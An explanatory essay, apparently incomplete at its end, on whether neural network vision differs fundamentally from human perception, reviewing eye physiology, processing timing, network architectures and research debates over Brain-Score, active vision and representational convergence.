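# Does neural network vision differ fundamentally from human perception?

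## How people and neural networks take in an image

Visual perception turns light into a usable account of what is there, such as a dog, a staircase or a friend across the street. People do this with two moving eyes and a large part of the brain. Artificial neural networks do it with layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, using very many example images. Such networks now match or exceed people on some visual tests, and neuroscientists use them as models of the visual brain. But the usual network takes in a picture quite differently from a person, and researchers disagree about how fundamental that difference is.

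### The eye and its movements

The retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, records some parts of an image in more detail than others, whereas a camera's sensor records every part equally well. The retina's cones (the receptors for colour and fine detail) are packed most densely in a small pit called the fovea. *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina* gives the fovea's width as 1.0 to 1.5 mm. The central fovea covers only 0.01% of the retina's area, yet 8 to 10% of the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles vision, processes its signals. *Perception and Action in Sports* gives a rule of thumb that the region of sharp sight is the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

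The rest of the visual field is the periphery. Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020) explain in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* that peripheral vision differs from central vision in more ways than blur. Viewers are less certain of where things are, and neighbouring objects make one another harder to recognise, an effect called crowding. Viewers perceive something closer to texture, so they can tell that a region is leafy or full of letters without making out individual leaves or letters. People hardly notice these limits. The whole scene seems about equally detailed, and researchers still debate how that impression arises.

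People move their eyes to see detail. A saccade is a quick jump of the eye from one point to another, and a fixation is the pause between jumps. *Vision toolkit part 1. Neurophysiological foundations and experimental paradigms in eye-tracking research* gives a typical rate of two to four saccades a second, which together take up about 10% of viewing time. At three a second, each fixation lasts roughly 300 milliseconds. Sensitivity drops during a saccade, so people see mostly during fixations.

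In *The visual system does not operate like a camera*, Rucci, Ahissar and colleagues (2025) point out that the eye keeps drifting during a fixation, the pause between saccades. This drift moves the image across many receptors, and vision tends to fade when an experimenter holds the image still on the retina. They were replying to the vision scientist Gur, who argues that each saccade's landing acts like a flash and that the small drifts afterwards serve no perceptual function. On Gur's account, a fixation is much like the still image that a network receives, whereas Rucci and colleagues hold that the input is never still in natural viewing. But they credit the drifts mainly with fine detail, so a still image may remain a fair approximation for coarse judgements such as telling a dog from a car.

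### The first sweep through the brain, and what follows it

Signals from the retina reach the cortex at an area called V1 and continue through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to an object's identity despite changes in its position and size. This route is called the ventral stream. The first pass along it is feedforward, meaning that signals move from input to output without any stage affecting an earlier one.

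Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, set an upper limit on how long the brain needs to sort a complex picture. They flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 ms each, too briefly for the eyes to explore them, and asked people to respond only if the picture contained an animal. People answered correctly about 94% of the time. Reaction times would have overestimated the processing time because they include the time it takes to carry out the response, so the researchers also recorded voltages at the scalp. About 150 ms after the picture appeared, a signal specific to the trials without an animal developed over the front of the head. The brain had therefore done enough visual processing by 150 ms to separate the two groups of pictures, even though animals come in very different shapes and poses.

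Neurons are slow, and in the short time recognition takes, a signal has to cross several brain areas with more than one connection in each. This leaves little time for signals to loop back. *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* recounts that researchers long thought object recognition in mammals was mostly feedforward for this reason. Later measurements are consistent with such rapid processing. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* cites about 260 ms for the earliest reliable hand responses in object recognition tasks, and only 120 ms for the earliest reliable eye movements towards a picture with an animal in it.

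The brain signals might reflect some simple property of the photographs, such as their balance of coarse and fine pattern, and have little to do with animals as such. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination* replicated a follow-up to the 1996 experiment more than twenty years later, with new images and equipment, and found differences between birds and other animals from about 125 ms. Some differences between categories appeared earlier, at 75 to 80 ms. The follow-up paper had attributed such early effects to perceptual differences that did not depend on the task, and only the effects at 125 to 160 ms to category.

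Processing continues after the first sweep. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) described how connections within each area, and from higher areas back to lower ones, keep changing what neurons respond to. This processing is called recurrent because a stage receives its own earlier output or that of later stages. Lamme and Roelfsema also proposed that the feedforward sweep probably cannot produce visual awareness, but timing alone cannot establish this.

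Mohsenzadeh et al. (2018) separated an initial sweep from later feedback by showing people pictures at very fast rates, in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) timed both in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*. Scalp recordings carried information about which object a person was seeing from about 70 ms, and recurrent processing altered that information from about 100 ms, most strongly around 200 ms. The 150 ms reported by Thorpe and colleagues falls between those last two times. Their result makes it plausible that one sweep can do most of the processing needed for a quick categorisation, but it does not rule out feedback by then.

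All of these timings come from pictures that appear suddenly on a screen. Rucci and colleagues warn against applying such results to natural viewing, where the scene is present all along and eye movements produce the changes on the retina.

### Three kinds of network

A convolutional network starts from a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Its first layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across the grid. At every position it multiplies the pixels under the window by the weights, adds up the products, and typically sets negative totals to zero. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right gives a large output at vertical edges where the left side is brighter than the right. Each filter produces a map of outputs, and the next layer applies its own filters to these maps. With 3 by 3 filters, a unit in the first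 layer depends on a 3 by 3 region of pixels, a unit in the second on a 5 by 5 region, and a unit in the third on a 7 by 7 region. Deeper units can therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

A unit's output is called its activation. A feature is a property of images that a unit, or a direction in the space of activations, responds to. The last layer turns the final activations into a score for each category. The primate visual system also has a hierarchy of stages that process local regions, but it has feedback connections that the standard convolutional network lacks.

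A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, a token, along with information about its position. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, in which every token gathers information from all the others. For token *i* the layer computes

output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

where *vⱼ* is the information that token *j* offers and *aᵢⱼ* is a weight between 0 and 1 for how relevant *j* is to *i*. The weights for each token add up to 1, and the network calculates them afresh for every image. Opposite corners of a picture can thus exchange information in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network with small filters needs many layers to connect them. The word "attention" can mislead here. In psychology it usually means favouring some things at the expense of others, often one after another, while a layer of self-attention computes its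 weights for all patches at once.

A vision-language model joins an image encoder, often a vision transformer, to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into visual tokens. The language model takes these tokens and the user's question and generates its answer one piece of text at a time, adding each piece to its input before computing the next. According to Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) in *An Exam for Active Observers*, the model usually encodes the image once, as a fixed sequence of visual tokens. They add that the model may still shift its attention among those tokens as it generates text, so later words can draw on different parts of the picture than earlier ones. Shifting attention cannot recover a detail that the encoder failed to pass on.

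Tools change how models take in an image. Zhang and colleagues gave models a workspace for writing and running code, which let the models enlarge part of a picture and inspect the result. One such system, Codex with GPT-5.5, made an average of 18 image-related tool calls per puzzle.

### One photograph, one second

A colour photograph of a market stall, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, shows a woman selling oranges, a dog under the table and a price sign at the edge. A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels cuts it into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers and becomes one token. In each layer, the network calculates how much weight each token gives to itself and to every other token, so one set of attention weights has 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries. The network processes the dog's ear and an empty stretch of wall at the same resolution and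 through the same number of layers. It gives its answer after the last layer, and if it receives the same photograph again, it repeats the same calculation.

Suppose a person looks at a print of the photograph, about fourteen thumbnails wide, at arm's length. By the rule of thumb above, the region they see sharply is roughly as large as one of the transformer's patches. The first fixation lands on the seller's face and lasts 300 ms, long enough for a first sweep through the visual cortex and a good deal of feedback. Meanwhile, peripheral vision picks up something dark and rough-textured at the lower left, and the eyes jump there, bringing the dog into sharp view. A third fixation takes in the price sign. After one second, the person has looked sharply at about 3 of the 196 patches, or 1.5% of the picture, and has coarser information about the rest. The eyes would have taken a different route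 if the person had had a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues cite the classic demonstration, the book *Eye Movements and Vision*, in which viewers' gaze followed different paths over the same painting when they had different tasks.

### Four contrasts that are easy to run together

The market stall example raises four separate questions, which can have different answers for the same system. The natural summary, that people see actively and over time while networks see passively and at a glance, combines them.

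One distinction is whether the input stays still or changes while the system processes it. A film changes from frame to frame, but a network that processes every frame separately treats the film as a set of separate photographs. Whether processing is feedforward or recurrent is a different distinction, since a recurrent network can run for many cycles on a single unchanging picture.

Processing can also be parallel or serial. Serial processing handles parts of a scene one after another, and each step depends on the last. Human vision does both, because the early visual areas respond to the whole visual field at once while the gaze moves from place to place. Finally, vision is active when the observer chooses where to look next based on what it has seen so far. An observer who is shown a sequence of views that someone else picked is passive, however much it remembers of them.

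*CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which these contrasts can be studied separately. The model, also called CanViT, is a vision transformer that receives small crops of a scene, each 128 pixels square (64 patches). It stores what it extracts in a lasting map of the whole scene and uses that map when it processes the next crop. Berreby and colleagues kept the network the same and varied the rule that supplied the crops. One rule repeatedly supplied the same view of the full scene, which isolated the effect of recurrence. Other rules supplied crops at random positions or followed a preset plan from coarse views to fine ones. Another rule chose the unvisited region where the model's uncertainty was highest. Berreby and colleagues also trained small additional networks, by trial and error, to choose the next crop using what CanViT had built up so far. With the uncertainty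 rule and these trained networks, earlier views influenced the choice of later ones.

| Case | Input | Flow of signals | Parts of the scene | Choice of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network or vision transformer, one photograph | still | feedforward | parallel | passive |
| The same network on separate video frames | changing | feedforward | parallel | passive |
| CanViT, same full view repeated | still | recurrent | parallel | passive |
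| CanViT, random crops | changing | recurrent | serial | passive |
| CanViT, crops guided by uncertainty | changing | recurrent | serial | active |
| Vision-language model without tools | still | feedforward encoder; generated text re-enters the language model | parallel encoding, serial text | passive |
| Person, first 150 ms after a flashed picture | one brief flash | mostly feedforward | parallel | passive |
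| Person looking freely | changing | recurrent | parallel and serial | active |

The contrasts are separable but not wholly independent. Active vision requires serial and recurrent processing, because an observer who chooses a view based on earlier ones has to retain something from them. Serial and recurrent processing do not require active vision, so an experiment that shows a benefit from feedback is not yet evidence about eye movements. Even "human vision" has no single place in the scheme, as the last two rows of the table show.

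### What "differs fundamentally" can mean

Two systems can differ in the answers they give, in their internal representations (the patterns of activity that stand for an image), or in the process that leads from image to answer. Each of these differences may be one of degree or of kind. When two systems differ in degree, they are at different points on the same scale, and more of what they already have, such as data, layers or time, can bring them closer together. A difference in kind means that one system lacks something that these additions can't provide.

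If a person names 95% of a set of photographs correctly and a network names 90%, that alone is a difference of degree. It would look more like a difference of kind if the network consistently mistook some pictures for something unrelated, however much it trained, while every person read them the same way at a glance. Even then, the cause might be the network's training examples rather than its design. Answers are the easiest thing to compare, but two systems can give the same answer for quite different reasons.

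Xie and colleagues showed people pictures of objects and followed each with a mask, a rapid series of meaningless textures, after either 17 ms or 600 ms. The early mask disrupts recurrent processing and is thought to leave the first sweep intact. A computer program that learned to identify the object from scalp recordings did only modestly worse with the early mask than with the late one. But when the researchers trained it on one condition and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell sharply for recordings from about 120 ms onwards. The brain carried information about the object in both conditions, but in different forms. A brain and a network may likewise both register that a picture shows a dog but encode it differently. The difference would be one of degree if they gave different weight to the same features, and closer to one of kind if the network relied on features that have no counterpart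 in human vision.

Differences in process are less clearly differences in kind than they seem, even though a loop is either present or absent. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain that any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps has a feedforward equivalent. To build it, one copies every stage once for each time step and joins the copies end to end, so three stages running for three steps become a chain of nine. The chain gives exactly the same answers, so behaviour on a given set of pictures cannot by itself show whether a system contains loops.

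Conversely, a feedforward network is a recurrent one whose loops all have zero strength. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite work by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, a widely used feedforward design. These networks become formally equivalent to recurrent networks when certain layers share the same weights, and they performed about as well with shared weights as without them.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte nonetheless hold that recurrence matters, for practical reasons. The equivalent feedforward chain may need more connections than a brain or a computer can hold. Its number of steps is also fixed in advance, whereas a recurrent network can stop early on an easy image and continue with a hard one. If a feedforward network could be any size, the difference in process would be one of degree. But when the number of connections is limited, as in any brain or machine, some recurrent solutions have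 no feedforward substitute, so it is reasonable to call the difference one of kind.

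## The view that machine vision is different in kind

Anyone who holds that machine vision differs in kind from human vision has to say what networks lack. The vision scientist Gur (2023), in *There is a fundamental, unbridgeable gap between DNNs and the visual cortex*, writes that the units of deep neural networks (DNNs, networks with many layers) have almost nothing in common with neurons. He thinks such networks at best label their inputs, while people perceive an object as a whole and keep its detail, which he believes no computational system can do. Other critics claim less, and their reasons are easier to examine. Some focus on how networks represent images, some on how networks perform in psychologists' experiments, and some on their lack of a moving body.

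### What a network is able to represent

Fabian Offert and Peter Bell, who approach machine vision from the humanities, argued in 2020 that it would still be biased even if every data set were perfect. They complained that critics mostly blame the training images. They accepted that a network trained on few photographs of dark-skinned faces will handle such faces badly, and that the obvious remedy is a better collection, but argued that this would leave another bias in place.

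Every learning system has inductive biases, which are general assumptions it applies to new examples. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting anywhere. Offert and Bell use the term *perceptual topology* for the set of inductive biases that determine what a vision system can represent. They use *perceptual bias* for the gap between that topology and the way we reasonably expect the system to represent the visual world. Perceptual bias therefore depends partly on our expectations, and better expectations would reduce it even if the machine stayed the same.

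Offert and Bell draw their evidence from feature visualisation, in which a computer starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to produce an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Without further constraints, the result is almost always a mass of very fine patterns in which a person can see no structure. They call this the syntactic form of perceptual bias, because it concerns the image's form rather than its meaning, and they connect it with convolutional networks' reliance on texture. Making the images readable requires extra constraints, which they think move the images away from what the network represents.

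The semantic form concerns objects. To a person, the dog under the market table is one thing in one place. In a convolutional network, one unit might respond to a floppy ear and another to brown fur, and the fur unit might also help the network to recognise a bear or a rug. The parts of the dog are spread over units that the network also uses for other objects. Offert and Bell say that this lack of coherence enables the network to recognise coherent objects, so they don't regard it as a malfunction.

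Offert and Bell then claim that there is an "irreconcilable difference" between the human and the machine perspective, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued in a 1974 essay that someone could know every physical fact about a bat and still not know what it is like to be one. Offert and Bell apply the same thought to networks, arguing that an outsider could know all the facts about an alien way of perceiving and still be unable to reconstruct the experience.

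This step is weak because Nagel assumed that bats have experiences, while Offert and Bell give no reason to think that a network has any. If it has none, there is no experience for us to fail to understand. Nagel's gap also separates people from bats, so it cannot set machines apart in particular. And it does not affect questions about representation, since biologists can explain how a bat locates a moth by its echoes without knowing how that feels.

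Another problem with the semantic argument is that it compares a person's experience of an object with the units inside a network. It would be fairer to compare units with neurons, and the difference might then be smaller. In the brain, too, many neurons together represent an object, and a single neuron helps represent many objects.

Convolutional networks still differ substantially from people. They respond to patterns that people neither notice nor expect, and their units often don't correspond to anything we have a word for. Offert and Bell trace this mainly to architecture, saying that the bias towards texture appears in all common convolutional designs. But they set aside attempts to build networks with different biases, on the grounds that thousands of networks of the existing sort were already in use. This is sensible for critics of deployed systems, but it means their argument cannot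 show that the difference is permanent. They also mention research suggesting that convolutional networks do acquire one human-like habit, closure, the tendency to see a broken outline as complete. Their definitions fit any vision system, including a vision transformer, but their visualisations come from InceptionV3, a convolutional network published in 2016. Someone would have to repeat the work on newer designs before extending the conclusion to them.

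### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

One reply is that networks predict the brain rather well, even if they represent images strangely. Neuroscientists have made this case with Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they predict neural recordings and behaviour. Several groups have called deep networks the best current models of human object recognition based on such results. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reject this inference in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the hands of a mechanical clock, though the two have quite different mechanisms.

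They support the analogy with simulations by Dujmović and colleagues, who compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They used representational similarity analysis, in which researchers show both systems the same images and measure how far apart each system's activity patterns are for every pair of images. The researchers then correlate the two sets of distances.

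Dujmović and colleagues found that a network could match monkey recordings about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs, even though it relied on small patches of pixels instead of the objects. Each training photograph had a patch added in a position that gave away the category, and the match depended on how these positions were arranged. For example, if the monkey's patterns of activity for cars and fruit are close together and those for animals are far from both, the car patch can be placed near the fruit patch and the animal patch far from them. A network that reads only the patches can then reproduce the monkey's pattern of distances. With other placements, the match fell.

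The patch is a confound, meaning that it varies with the property of interest and can produce the same result. Ordinary photographs also contain confounds. Bear-shaped things usually have fur, so a network that responds to fur may predict the activity of neurons that respond to the shape of a bear. Bowers and colleagues suspect that this happens often, but their direct evidence of it in the regression-based scores used in Brain-Score was unpublished at the time.

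They also found the data limited. At the time, Brain-Score's comparison with the inferior temporal cortex used five studies with a total of three monkeys. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from V1, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, placing it outside the top 110.

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely on controlled experiments, in which the experimenter changes one property of an image and observes the effect. In one of their examples, people learned a set of simple line figures and then saw two kinds of altered copy. The first kind moved one line from above its neighbour to below it, which changed few pixels. The second kind moved two lines and changed more pixels, but every line stayed above or below the same neighbours. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first. Networks mistook both, even after explicit training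 on relations such as above and below.

Another example involves crowding, the interference between neighbouring objects. A square drawn around two short vertical lines makes it harder for people to judge whether the upper line is shifted left or right. Adding more squares in a row makes the judgement easier again, apparently because people group the squares together and see the lines as separate. Standard networks do not improve when more squares are added.

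The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries by other researchers. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), some of whom developed Brain-Score, replied that a model of vision has to accept images as input, and that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model that does. They added that hypotheses about hand-drawn figures cover almost none of the images a person might see. They had begun to turn the psychological findings into Brain-Score tests, and on one test of shape perception some networks already matched the human data as closely as the noise in that data allows.

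Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* that a sufficiently large neural network can approximate any dynamical system, so a failed experiment refutes one network, not the whole class. This is correct, but if networks can express any mechanism, it is no great discovery that vision works like one of them.

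Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, addressed most directly whether the difference is one of kind. They accepted many of the failures on the list and thought some praise of networks had been exaggerated. But they wrote that a difference in behaviour is a snapshot in time, and that Bowers and colleagues had given no convincing evidence that any of these tasks is beyond networks in principle. They were not surprised that networks fail at other kinds of tasks, since most vision networks learn to label still photographs.

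*Where do the hypotheses come from* (Anderson, Storrs and Fleming, 2023) describes a case in which changing the training goal led networks to make human-like errors. People systematically misjudge how glossy a surface is because its shape and the lighting affect their judgement. A system trained to give the correct gloss failed to predict human judgements, but networks trained only to summarise and predict images, without being given correct answers, made the same pattern of errors as people.

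In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues denied that they had ever recommended giving up on networks. Modifying standard networks was the first of four approaches they had endorsed. They accepted the gloss result as a real success, along with evidence that networks trained on photographs pick up many of the shape cues that stay the same when an object turns, but they called such successes exceptions. In their view, a model must explain experimental results, and accepting photographs as input is a bonus. They argued that an older model called JIM, which recognises only simple line drawings, met that requirement better because it captures people's sensitivity to the relations between parts. They also said that DiCarlo and colleagues had not attempted to answer the objection about confounds.

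Bowers and colleagues were right that a network can score highly without sharing a mechanism with human vision, and this is the part of their case most likely to hold up. It removes an argument for similarity, but it isn't evidence that high-scoring networks work differently from human vision. That evidence has to come from the controlled experiments, each of which tests particular networks with particular training.

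In their reply, Bowers and colleagues also concede that the human visual system is itself a neural network that takes images as input, though it differs from current DNNs in many fundamental ways. This weakens any claim that the two differ in kind. They attribute the present differences to both training and architecture. They doubt that human vision evolved to classify images, and they suspect that networks need additional mechanisms to represent relations between parts. Their warning about prediction applies to any future model that researchers judge by its predictions, including transformers. The failures they list may not apply to new kinds of model, so researchers would have to test each kind separately.

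### An observer that can move

Several commentators suggested building networks that use vision to guide action. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when some computer scientists turned against the prevailing theory of David Marr. In Aloimonos's (1993) summary, Marr held that vision turns a set of images into a complete and accurate representation of the scene. Scott's (2011) lecture notes, *CSE668 Principles of Animate Vision Spring 2011*, describe this approach as disembodied and independent of any task. Ruzena Bajcsy argued in 1988 that a perceiver should control how it gathers data, according to its goal and what it has understood so far. She recommended accepting imperfect data and planning around them instead of trying to clean them up.

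In the same year Aloimonos, Weiss and Bandyopadhyay gave the idea a mathematical form. They proved that several problems that are ill-posed for a passive observer become well-posed for one that controls the position or direction of its own eyes or cameras. A problem is well-posed, as the mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined it, if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the data changes that solution only slightly. Otherwise it is ill-posed. *Visual shape computation* (1988) lists several ill-posed problems, which involve working out an object's shape from shading, texture, outline, stereo or motion.

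Judging distance gives the simplest illustration. Suppose a camera has focal length *f*, and a point lies a distance *Z* in front of it and a distance *X* to the right. The image of the point falls at

*x* = *fX* / *Z*

from the centre of the sensor. The camera measures *x*, but one equation cannot settle two unknowns. With *f* = 50 mm and *x* = 10 mm, the point could be 1 m away and 20 cm to the right, or 10 m away and 2 m to the right. A doll's house nearby and a real house further off can give the same picture.

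Now the camera moves a known distance *b* to the right. The image of the point shifts to

*x′* = *f*(*X* − *b*) / *Z*

and subtracting this from the first equation gives

*Z* = *fb* / (*x* − *x′*).

If *b* is 100 mm and the image has shifted from 10 mm to 5 mm, then *Z* = 50 × 100 / 5 = 1,000 mm, so the point must be 1 m away. An error of 1 mm in measuring the shift would put the estimate anywhere between 83 cm and 125 cm. Moving further makes the estimate more precise. After a move of 400 mm, the shift is 20 mm and the same error gives a range of 95 to 105 cm.

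Choosing where to move provides only part of this gain. The unique answer comes from having two views a known distance apart, which a fixed pair of cameras also supplies. The calculation assumes that the point stays still and that the observer can find it again in the second image. Matching points is hard, which helps explain why stereo and motion are themselves on the list of ill-posed problems.

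Regularisation is another remedy, and it needs no movement. It narrows down the possible solutions by adding assumptions about the world, such as that surfaces are mostly smooth. A network trained to estimate depth from single photographs learns such assumptions from its examples. Its estimates will usually be right, but a photograph of a realistic enough doll's house will fool it, as it would fool a person who sees only the photograph.

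Some active systems still face the ambiguity. CanViT, the model that chooses its own crops of a scene, gets more detail about part of a picture but never a second viewpoint. The same is true of a vision-language model that enlarges part of a photograph.

Some members of the movement came to think the early argument had conceded too much to Marr. According to Fermüller and Aloimonos, most studies treated activity merely as a way to regularise the old reconstruction problems. Aloimonos argued that a general-purpose observer exists only in theory, because nothing in nature is general.

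Dana Ballard's "animate vision" followed this line by giving each task its own visual behaviour, with no more representation than the task requires. University at Buffalo's *Purposive vision paradigms*, another set of lecture notes, illustrates the approach with texture homing. An observer looking for the dog's fur scores how well the texture at its current fixation matches the fur, then shifts its gaze a little and scores the match again. If the score has risen, it continues in that direction, and if the score has fallen, it tries another. The observer can find the dog without building a model of the market, because it needs to carry only one bit of information from each step to the next, whether the match got better or worse.

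In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë took the idea furthest, with a theory of what seeing is. When a person walks forward, the image on the retina expands. When the eyes turn, it shifts across the retina, and when the person walks round a cup, the handle comes into view or disappears. O'Regan and Noë call such regularities sensorimotor contingencies, and they hold that seeing consists in exploring the world with a practical mastery of them. On this account the brain doesn't need a detailed inner picture, because the eyes can return to the scene whenever a detail matters. That would also explain why people hardly notice how coarse their peripheral vision is.

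A network that labels photographs has no such mastery, however accurate its labels, because nothing it does changes its input. Embodiment is the clearest candidate for a difference in kind that any of these critics offers. It applies as much to the latest vision transformer as to the convolutional networks of 2012, as long as each only receives pictures that someone else took.

The account has trouble explaining how people recognise briefly flashed images. People in the experiment by Thorpe and colleagues recognised animals without time to move their eyes. O'Regan and Noë could answer that these people had already acquired their mastery over a lifetime of moving about. But then recognition at a glance would depend on how the observer learned, and a machine could learn in the same way. O'Regan and Noë discuss a missile guidance system that has mastered the contingencies of tracking an aeroplane,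 since it can steer and speed up in ways that change its camera image predictably. They don't think this makes the missile visually aware, because on their account awareness also requires using that mastery in thought and planning. Their theory therefore separates passive networks from people, but it leaves open whether a robot that learns to see by moving its own camera belongs with the networks or with people.

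## The views that the difference is one of degree, or begins after the first glance

Human recognition at a glance, before the eyes can move, can be fairly compared with that of a network given one still image. One view is that networks already do roughly what the brain does in that short time, and that better training, more data and larger models can close the remaining gaps. Another is that networks resemble the brain only during the first glance, because looking for longer involves operations that a single pass through a network cannot carry out.

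### What the brain achieves in one fixation

Most of these comparisons are based on core object recognition, which DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) defined in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* It is the ability to identify or categorise an object in the central visual field after less than 200 ms of viewing, a time that fits within a single fixation, without any hint about where or what the object will be. The viewer must succeed despite changes in the object's position, size, pose, lighting and background.

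The task is hard because a dog almost never produces the same pattern on the retina twice. DiCarlo and his co-authors describe the problem geometrically. If a brain area has *N* neurons, its response to a picture is a list of *N* firing rates, which is a point in a space with *N* dimensions. As the dog turns or walks away, the point moves, and all the possible views of the dog together form a surface. Early in the visual system, the surfaces for different objects are tangled, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Later areas flatten and separate them, until a simple rule can tell a dog from everything else:

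*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *wₙrₙ* > *θ*

Here *r*₁ to *rₙ* are the firing rates of *n* neurons, the *w*s are fixed weights and *θ* is a threshold. No choice of weights works well on signals from the retina. In the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the end of the ventral stream, the rule needs only a few hundred neurons and about 50 ms of their activity, starting about 100 ms after the picture appears.

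DiCarlo and colleagues think a largely feedforward process produces this result, since each area starts to respond only about 10 ms after the one before it. They call this the simplest hypothesis but allow for very fast loops within an area. Their description would also fit a convolutional network, which transforms an image layer by layer until a weighted sum can separate the categories.

### Networks that predict neurons

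Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) tested this resemblance in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of monkeys viewing 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, each on a randomly chosen background. They also generated thousands of small convolutional networks and measured how well each one supported object recognition and predicted the recordings. To predict a site's responses, they found the weighted sum of a network's outputs that best matched those responses on some of the images, then tested that sum on others.

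Networks that were better at recognition also predicted the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks that the researchers had optimised for recognition without using neural data. A larger network, also built for recognition, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the variation in a recording site's responses that does not come from noise), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

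Yamins and colleagues also checked whether the match only reflected the categories, since any two systems that separate boats from faces will agree to some extent. An imaginary observer with perfect knowledge of the labels predicted the neurons' responses less well than the network did. According to *STSBench*, later work found a correspondence along the whole visual pathway, with early layers predicting V1 and later ones predicting V4 and IT.

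This is the central result for those who think the difference is one of degree. Nobody had fitted the networks' internal weights to the brain, yet training for the same task led to similar responses. But about half of the explainable variance remained unexplained, and random backgrounds don't remove confounds within the object, such as bear-shaped things usually having fur. Other kinds of training can also produce a good match. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained networks only to predict brain scans, and these rivalled the best networks trained on tasks. The 2014 result is therefore evidence that learning to recognise objects makes a network more brain-like, but weaker evidence that both systems work in the same way.

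### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Networks also make errors that no person would make, which seems to count against any deep similarity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, replied with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they drop their toys.

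One of Firestone's examples of an unfair comparison uses small patches of photographs. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but that their accuracy drops sharply if the patch is slightly smaller. The accuracy of networks declined gradually on the same patches. Ullman's group concluded that people recognise objects from indivisible "atoms" and that networks do not, which would be a difference in kind. But the group had found the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and networks still needed different patches, so different features were useful to each, but Firestone considers this difference less significant and more likely to change.

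Fair testing can also confirm a difference. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone accepted this failure as a real limitation of those designs, because acuity could not explain it and people and networks chose between the same two answers.

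It is less certain that this limitation comes from a lack of feedback. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues argue from their own experiments that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks of this type. Firestone, who cited an early version of their work, described the networks' solution as inefficient brute force. If a feedforward network can learn the task but needs far more examples than a person, the difference in answers is one of degree, even if the two learn in very different ways.

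Researchers still use the distinction between performance and competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites it alongside work by Hu and Frank, who showed that extra demands in a task can mask what a model can do. But the distinction does not resolve an important disagreement. Firestone counts the eye's blurry periphery and a network's inability to explore as constraints on performance, and he takes the object of study to be processing in the mind, not the eye. O'Regan and Noë would reject this because they think seeing consists in exploring. In their view, a test that removes eye movements to make the comparison fair also removes part of vision.

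### Whether capable networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and argued that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training goal or type of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will approach the same statistical model of that world.

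To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues looked at which images each one treats as similar. For an image *i*, they found the *k* other images whose activations in network A were closest to those of *i*, and did the same for network B. The agreement for that image is

*sᵢ* = |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

where *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours and the top line counts the images that appear in both. If *k* is 10 and the networks share four neighbours for a photograph of a dog, the agreement is 0.4. The score for the two networks is the average over all the images. Two networks that picked neighbours at random from *n* images would score about *k*/*n*.

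Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well across many tasks resembled one another closely, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given only the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

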